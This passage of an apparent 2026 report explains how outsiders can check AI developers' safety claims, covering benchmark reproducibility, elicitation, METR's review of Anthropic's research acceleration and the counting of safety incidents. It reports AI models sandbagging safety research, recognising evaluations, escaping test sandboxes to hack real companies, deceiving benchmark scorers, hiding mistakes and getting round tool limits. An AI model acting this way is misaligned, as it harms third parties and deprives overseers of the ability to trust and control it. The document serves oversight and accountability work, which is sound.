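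Missing settings make these disagreements hard to resolve. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For 180 combinations with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 percent of these settings on average, and the developers' records none. Some developers may have published the settings elsewhere, in a form the database did not capture.

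In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers to see whether outsiders could verify them using only the information released alongside them. Only 21 percent were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what a tester would need. The sample is small, so the 21 percent is a rough estimate, and an unverifiable claim may still be true.

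Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* reports a higher figure from a larger sample. Of 412 claims in model cards and evaluation reports, 38.1 percent were well supported. Among safety claims, the share was 26.3 percent. The two audits used different scales, and Mahule's sample included reports from HELM, an independent testing project, so the higher figure doesn't show that developers have improved.

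Comparisons with rival models should be checked separately, because a developer can gain a lead by using a low score for its rival. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) studied a random sample of 40 reports on models with downloadable weights. In only eight had the developer re-run the rival models under the same conditions, while 22 copied at least some rival scores from other reports. Only eight of the 40 included any third-party evaluation. Language models coded the reports and no person has checked their coding, though a program confirmed that the quotations they relied on were real.

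Cost is one reason so few people repeat these tests. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a project that spent $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once, or about $500 per combination. Newer models can cost far more to test. Running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, cost $26,000 even at its most efficient setting. A checker who can't afford to repeat every test can re-run a random sample of a developer's scores, as long as the developer doesn't choose the sample.

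## Checking findings that a model is not dangerous

When a developer reports that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the evidence is often a low test score. A low score is harder to check than a high one, which shows that the model can do the task unless it had already seen the answers. A low score shows only that one team, with one set of tools and a limited number of attempts, did not get the model to succeed. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance, and weak elicitation lowers the score without anyone publishing a false number.

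A second team that gets a much higher score refutes the finding. A second team that gets the same low score doesn't confirm it, because both may have missed what a more skillful user would discover. Even complete failure proves less than it seems to. If a model fails a task in all *n* independent attempts, then with 95 percent confidence

highest plausible chance of success per attempt = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

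This is 26 percent after ten failures and 3 percent after 100.

Outsiders often can't run a second test, because developers do much of this testing before release, sometimes on versions they never publish. The public version usually has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, so an outsider who tests it measures its refusals as well as its knowledge. Suppose a model could answer 70 of 100 questions about dangerous viruses but refuses 60 of those. It scores 10 percent, but would score 70 percent for someone who got around the safeguards. Developers' own figures can have the same flaw. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on developers that published results only for models with safeguards already applied.

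### Questions for the developer

A checker can learn a lot from four questions, even without access to the model.

- What result would have led the developer to call the model dangerous? Without such a limit, no score can count against the developer's conclusion.
- Did the developer set the limit before seeing the score? A dated safety policy or the report on an earlier model can show this.
- How much effort went into elicitation? The answer should cover the tools, the time and number of attempts allowed, whether the safeguards were off, and whether the score was still rising when the team stopped.
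- What did a second team obtain on the same tasks? The checker can compare the two scores in the same way as ordinary benchmark scores, but should look for a second score that is higher.

### The 2025 review of company reports

In June 2025 the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the danger tests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published, and concluded that the companies rarely explained why their results indicated safety (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*).

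OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI still judged the model to be below its high-risk threshold, though "on the cusp", and did not say what result would have changed that judgment. Another OpenAI system solved 70 percent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and OpenAI again did not say what score would have been too high. Anthropic mentioned limits of this kind for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

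Anthropic also seems to have changed how it treated one test. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described its version of a laboratory biology benchmark as saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the test to rule out danger. In its report on the next generation, Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the threshold and did not repeat the warning.

The clearest evidence of weak elicitation comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic and METR both ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6, on the same subset of tasks.

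| Model | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.6 | Anthropic | 0.21 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 0.24 |
| Sonnet 3.6 | METR | 0.51 |

The gap between the two testers' scores was ten times as large as the gap between the two models' scores. If a developer had set its danger limit at 0.4, the same model would have passed one team's test and failed the other's. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain the difference.

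Epoch AI tested the same version of the model on ordinary science questions and scored it 10 points below Anthropic's published figure. Anthropic's score was higher than the outside score where a high score helps sales, and lower where a low score is reassuring. Two cases can't establish a pattern, especially since Stein-Perlman describes the elicitation examples as cherry-picked.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The same model could produce a change of that size, since eight independent attempts with a 15 percent chance each would produce at least one success 73 percent of the time. Whether a test should allow several attempts depends on the threat, because they are realistic when a user can easily recognize the best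 result, as in much programming, but less so when each failure is expensive or attracts attention.

Tests can also exaggerate danger. One commenter on the review argued that high limits are reasonable because tests at the time were short, while real projects require a model to keep track of much more information. This is a good reason to set a high limit, but it doesn't justify leaving the limit unstated.

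### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover six subjects:

- the threat that the test is relevant to, and which results would indicate or rule out danger
- the number and type of questions, and how the evaluators graded the answers
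- the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- the performance of human experts or another comparison
- the conclusion, what would have proved it wrong, and whether the developer recorded this in advance

When details could help an attacker, the standard lets a developer show them privately to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

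*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts assessed most tests separately, the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were met by none. None of the three reports gave sample questions, fully described elicitation or stated a concrete result that would have disproved its conclusions, so an outsider could not fully answer the most important questions about any of them.

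The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The highest count was 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports came out before the standard, so the developers could not have followed it. But Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports from that period were probably worse.

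Two of the omissions changed how the results looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, so that comparison favors the model.

In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which each question had one correct answer, which suggested that o3 was no more dangerous than o1. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later required the models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent compared with 35 percent for o1. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not ignored published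 guidance.

STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is. A report could meet every criterion and still describe poor elicitation, although readers could then see that it was poor.

### What has changed since 2025

Outside evaluators now see more of the evidence. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other private material with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025. METR's *Updates* list several more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, and pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

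These reviewers sometimes disagree with the developer in public. One section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research dangerously, and relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR reviewed that section in May (2026) and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such effects. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated it completely.

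Tests for dangerous capabilities have become less useful. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' ability to automate research was getting harder to measure. Once models do well on every available test, a developer can no longer use a low score to rule out danger and has to rely on other evidence, such as the speed of its own research.

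### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI research, which could leave too little time for safety work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

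In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. It wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR examined this claim between August 12 and October 29. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and they interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times. Anthropic gave them

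- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- measurements from training, and the computing power used for each kind of training
- figures on staff numbers and how much they used AI
- analyses of how much AI sped up the work
- forecasts for a future model

METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. This matters because a model can speed up research inside the company long before the public hears of it. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models. It therefore depended on Anthropic's scores for those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

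METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
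|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval includes 2, so the index alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR offered two explanations for why the figure across all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

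An outsider could not have reproduced the estimate of 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone fit a pattern of one sudden jump and otherwise unchanged progress. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but was very unsure of this figure. It thought other factors probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025.

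### Why METR disagreed with the August report

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

METR objected to the public wording after comparing it with a private version of the same report. Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

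The public sentence was not false, since Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, and the private version described that estimate as more likely too high than too low. But readers could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold, or that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. A checker who is told that a figure is "below the limit" should therefore ask for the estimate and its range.

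The two sides may also have been measuring slightly different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's main estimate compares today's progress with past progress, whatever the cause. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. Progress with AI would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without it (2 / 1.2), so both statements could be true.

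Speed-up figures for individual researchers differ even more. Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that this is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

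speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labor × speed-up in experiment computing)

With no extra computing power, labor would have to speed up about four to nine times, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because ideas become harder to find as research advances. The result depends heavily on the assumed formula, but it shows why a checker should find out what "12 times" and "twice" each measure before treating them as contradictory.

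### What Anthropic redacted and how it responded

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow progress and, according to Cotra, its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

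Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models faster would help competitors. The redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgment. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to combine it. Another team with the same data might reach a different estimate.

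*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment when asked about the findings. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra had argued from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The two positions differ on the evidence but have the same consequence under the policy, because either observed or expected acceleration is enough.

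### Models that distort their own results

Even a developer that discloses everything can publish a misleading result if the model behaves differently during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behavior, but it makes good behavior in the test weaker evidence of how the model will act elsewhere.

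A model may also do worse work than it could without saying so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 percent under the capabilities description. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this behavior. An earlier model showed almost no gap between the two descriptions. A model that held back in the same way on a test of dangerous abilities would appear safer than it is, though these tasks did not test such abilities.

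Evaluators can look for underperformance by reading the reasoning that a model writes while it works. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes doing this for OpenAI's GPT-5 with the help of another AI system, and concludes that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Neither check is fully independent, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behavior and the checklist relies on the developer's answers.

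A checker can also repeat OpenAI's comparison by giving the model equivalent tasks with a worrying description and a neutral one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 10 versus 16 percent, with a 5 percent false positive rate, the checker would need about 490 independent items under each description. The comparison would still miss a model that recognized both versions as tests and held back equally on each.

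## Checking counts of safety incidents

A developer's count of safety incidents can be far too low even if everything it reports is true. The count depends on what the developer treats as an incident, how hard it looks and whether it reports what it finds. Outsiders can check a benchmark score by re-running the benchmark, but incidents missing from a count have already happened and are often recorded only in the developer's own logs.

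### What the laws count

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
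- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

New York's amended RAISE Act follows this definition closely. The EU AI Act sets a lower bar for a "serious incident", covering malfunctions that lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the EU definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

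In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance defines near misses separately.

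A reporting duty has little effect on incidents that nobody notices. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law on the legal database Counsel Stack. The state also accepts reports from the public and could compare them with the developers' reports, but the public rarely sees what happens inside a company's tests.

### The Hugging Face breach

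On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed limited private data. Semafor reports that about 700 agents took part in the attacks, which were part of a wider effort to fool the program that scored a cybersecurity benchmark.

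*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, reports that California officials said the breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Access to limited private data is far less serious than death, injury or a billion dollars in damage. The deception category fits better because the agents were trying to fool a scorer, but it also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The American guidance would almost certainly count the breach, because the models broke through the limits of their test without being told to. An accurate count for July 2026 could therefore include or omit the breach.

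The unit of counting matters as much as the definition. The breach can be counted as one incident, 700 attacking agents or one affected company. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, combines the breach with separate intrusions by Anthropic's models. Before comparing two counts, a checker should find out what each treats as a single incident.

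Outsiders later examined the breach, but only with OpenAI's permission. Semafor reports that three external investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, for METR's investigation. They found about 1,300 transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did during a run) and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such a breach.

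### Anthropic's search of its own records

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for similar cases, and by the next day it had found three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet.

All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environment.

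In its July review, Anthropic used an AI-driven search to find the relevant runs quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while preparing files for METR and found a fourth incident among them.

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target |
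| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realized the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

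The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, so a checker who relied on complaints from victims would have missed both. PyPI, the public software registry where Mythos 5 published its package, automatically removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own search.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

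### What the search could have missed

Finding all four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the search works. A search that detects such incidents just under half the time would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

The first stage could miss an incident that left no sign of internet access in the transcript, such as damage to the company's own systems. The second stage depended on Claude's judgment, and Anthropic's other tests give some reason to doubt that judgment. The company tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the model was in a simulation. The large search did find that incident, but it could have missed others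 because of the same weakness.

The search also covered only Anthropic's own records, and other testers have records too. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its own report on August 4. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone.

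"No others of similar or greater severity" also leaves room for many lesser incidents. On October 9 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four more kinds of behavior, which the company considered much less severe:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee
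- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool

Hoefer reports that in one case, a model could not load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. In another, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, but then found it in their records, marked as spam. An outside organization's records can therefore confirm an incident even if the organization never noticed it.

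Anthropic also changed its view of the first three incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after a closer look, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. This change would have raised a count of alignment failures from zero to three without any new incident.

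*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, searched for leaked passwords to online services and uploaded files to the public internet. OpenAI announced at the same time that any employee could flag a suspected incident for review. It promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but set no fixed limit for complex ones. These rules make the decision to report more predictable, but OpenAI still decides which cases to publish.

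### Estimating how many incidents two searches missed

If two separate searches look for the same incidents, their overlap can give an estimate of how many both missed. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose the first search finds *n1* incidents, the second finds *n2*, and *m* appear in both. The second search found *m* of the *n1* incidents on the first list. If it found the same share of all *N* incidents, then

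n2 / N = m / n1

and therefore

N = n1 × n2 / m

For example, if a developer's safety team lists 40 incidents, an outside auditor lists 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists together contain 50 different incidents, so about 10 are missing from both.

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- Both searches cover the same period and use the same definition.
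- The searches are independent, so an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second.
- Incidents are about equally easy to find. If both searches easily find dramatic incidents and miss quiet ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.
- The checker correctly recognizes when two records describe the same incident. If the checker overlooked five of the 20 matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 60 to 80.

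Researchers have used the method to check official injury figures. The US government estimates workplace injuries and illnesses from a survey of employers, who may prefer to report few. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) matched the survey's records for Michigan from 1999 to 2001 with other databases, including workers' compensation claims. They calculated that the national system had missed 61 percent of cases. When they used capture-recapture to estimate the cases missing from every database as well, the figure rose to as much as 68 percent.

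Even the higher figure could be too low, because an employer who leaves an injury out of the survey may also discourage the worker from claiming compensation. Errors in matching names, however, would inflate the estimate.

The formula gives a nearly worthless estimate for Anthropic's searches. The earlier searches and the large search found the same four incidents, so the estimate is 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, with none missing. But one company ran all the searches, relied on AI in each, and knew the earlier results before it began the large one. If ten more incidents had left no trace that these searches could recognize, the estimate would still be four.

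A second list of incidents is useful only if it comes from someone who has not seen the first, or from a different kind of record. Anthropic agreed in September to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. METR could look for more incidents, but it already knew about the four that Anthropic had published, so its search could not be fully independent of Anthropic's.

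Network logs would be a better second source, because they record a computer's connections regardless of what the model writes about them. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected such logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. They also asked again whether anyone had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23, because they said the company had not answered the first time.

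A checker can also measure what share of incidents a search finds by planting realistic records of invented incidents among the real ones, without telling the search team which they are. If the team finds 45 of 50, the search detects about 90 percent of incidents like these. Even if the team finds all 50, the search could still be missing up to about 6 percent. The test gives little information about how well the search finds kinds of incidents that nobody thought to invent.

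### Why random sampling finds so little

An auditor who doesn't trust the developer's search could read a random sample of transcripts instead. This works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If the sample contains no incidents, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the incident rate is at most about 3 divided by the number of transcripts read, the same formula that applies to a model that fails every attempt at a task. For a sample of 30,000, that limit is 1 in 10,000. Among 481 million transcripts, that rate would mean up to about 48,000 incidents, so a sample with none would be weak evidence that there were only four.

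The known incidents came from seven runs. If each run is one transcript, a random sample of 30,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of including any of them. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the auditor would have to read about 168 million transcripts. The incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so even 30,000 transcripts could be a lot to read.

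Sampling works much better where incidents are likely. The 141,006 runs in the July review contained six of the seven incident runs, so a random sample of 30,000 of them would have had a 76 percent chance of including at least one of the six. An auditor could also sample from the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. If a random 30,000 of those Claude had cleared contained no serious incident, Claude probably missed no more than about 920 in that group. That limit is much tighter than 48,000, but it would not cover the 472 million transcripts that the first stage never flagged.

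### Public lists and company filings

Outsiders also keep lists of incidents. METR has counted 44 cases in which leading developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's list covers several companies and many kinds of misbehavior, so it doesn't show that Anthropic missed 40 incidents.

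Several public databases collect AI incidents of all kinds, mostly from news reports. Mengesha and colleagues warn that these databases include only a fraction of all harms and favor dramatic events reported in English. A capture-recapture estimate based on two of them would therefore underestimate the total, because both tend to include the same well-publicized cases and neither can include an incident that nobody has made public.

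The databases are more useful for testing whether companies disclose what is already known. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents since 2016 and compared it with filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Companies must describe their important risks in these filings and can be held legally liable for misleading statements.

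The researchers used language models to sort both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination and security flaws. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after the event, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk in each filing.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
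| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

These figures overstate disclosure, because a general warning that AI may make mistakes can count as disclosing a type of risk. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Chincholikar and Chawla had also examined SEC filings after AI incidents and found that companies rarely mention specific incidents.

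An incident missing from a company's filings doesn't show that the company broke the rules. Filings need only cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident can seriously hurt someone without affecting the company's finances. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

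The classification also affects the result. With seven broad categories of risk instead of 24, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure falls from 50 to 42 percent. If a warning about any AI harm counts as a match, the share falls to 26 percent. Filings also contain no information about companies that don't have to submit them. Anthropic filed to go public only in October 2026, after the study's data end.

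### What regulators found in self-driving crash reports

Car crashes are easier to check because they often leave police reports, video and witnesses. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. NHTSA has checked these reports and found that some were incomplete, late or missing.

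In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. It then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Counting crashes would not have revealed the omission, because Cruise had reported this one. A checker also needs to compare the description of an incident with video or other evidence.

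Late reports can make a recent count too low. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes, although the rules required them within one or five days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it.

A company may also fail to report a crash because it doesn't know about it. In its 2024 findings on Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA noted that Tesla mostly received automatic crash data when an airbag or similar device had gone off. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes that police record, according to the regulator's national data. Tesla could learn of other crashes in other ways, but a count based mainly on the automatic data would miss most of them. Police records made it possible to estimate this gap, but nobody keeps comparable records of what AI agents do on the internet.

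### Why a rising count may be good news

More incidents in a developer's report may mean that its models have become more dangerous, that people use them more, or that the developer has become better at finding problems. Mengesha and colleagues recommend separating these factors. In simplified form,

published count = number of uses × incidents per use × share found × share reported

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests in one year, one test in 1,000 leads to an incident, and the developer finds 20 percent of the incidents. If it reports everything it finds, it publishes 20 incidents. The next year it doubles the number of tests, halves the incident rate and finds 80 percent of the incidents. It now publishes 80, four times as many, although each test is half as likely to cause one.

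The best way to tell these explanations apart is to apply the new search method to old transcripts, if the developer has kept them. If it finds as many incidents per run in last year's transcripts as in this year's, the models have probably not become more dangerous.

It also helps to count incidents by when they happened, not when the developer disclosed them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many incidents between July and October 2026, but some had happened months earlier, so counting by disclosure date could suggest a sudden deterioration. The earliest of the six that OpenAI disclosed in September had happened the previous October, and Anthropic's fourth intrusion took place in January. Figures for the most recent months will usually be too low at first. Anthropic's model sent its false police tip in July, for example, but the company did not detect it until late September.

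A single database entry can also cover many cases. In one database, Mengesha and colleagues found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some described problems affecting many users at once. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither increase is a reliable measure of how much more dangerous chatbots became, because both depend on what people reported.

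Better safeguards can reduce the number of incidents even if the models behave no better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An attempt that would once have become an incident is now a near miss. The public is safer, but to find out whether the models themselves have improved, a checker also needs the number of blocked attempts.

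## Deciding whether a doubtful figure is false

A failed test makes a figure more suspicious, but how much more depends partly on how common manipulation is. If few figures are manipulated, most of the ones a test flags will be genuine, even if the test is good. The checker can use Bayes' rule to combine the test result with how likely manipulation seemed beforehand.

### Weighing a failed test

Suppose reporters have manipulated 5 percent of their figures. A test flags 80 percent of the manipulated figures and 10 percent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 figures, the results would be:

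| | Manipulated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |

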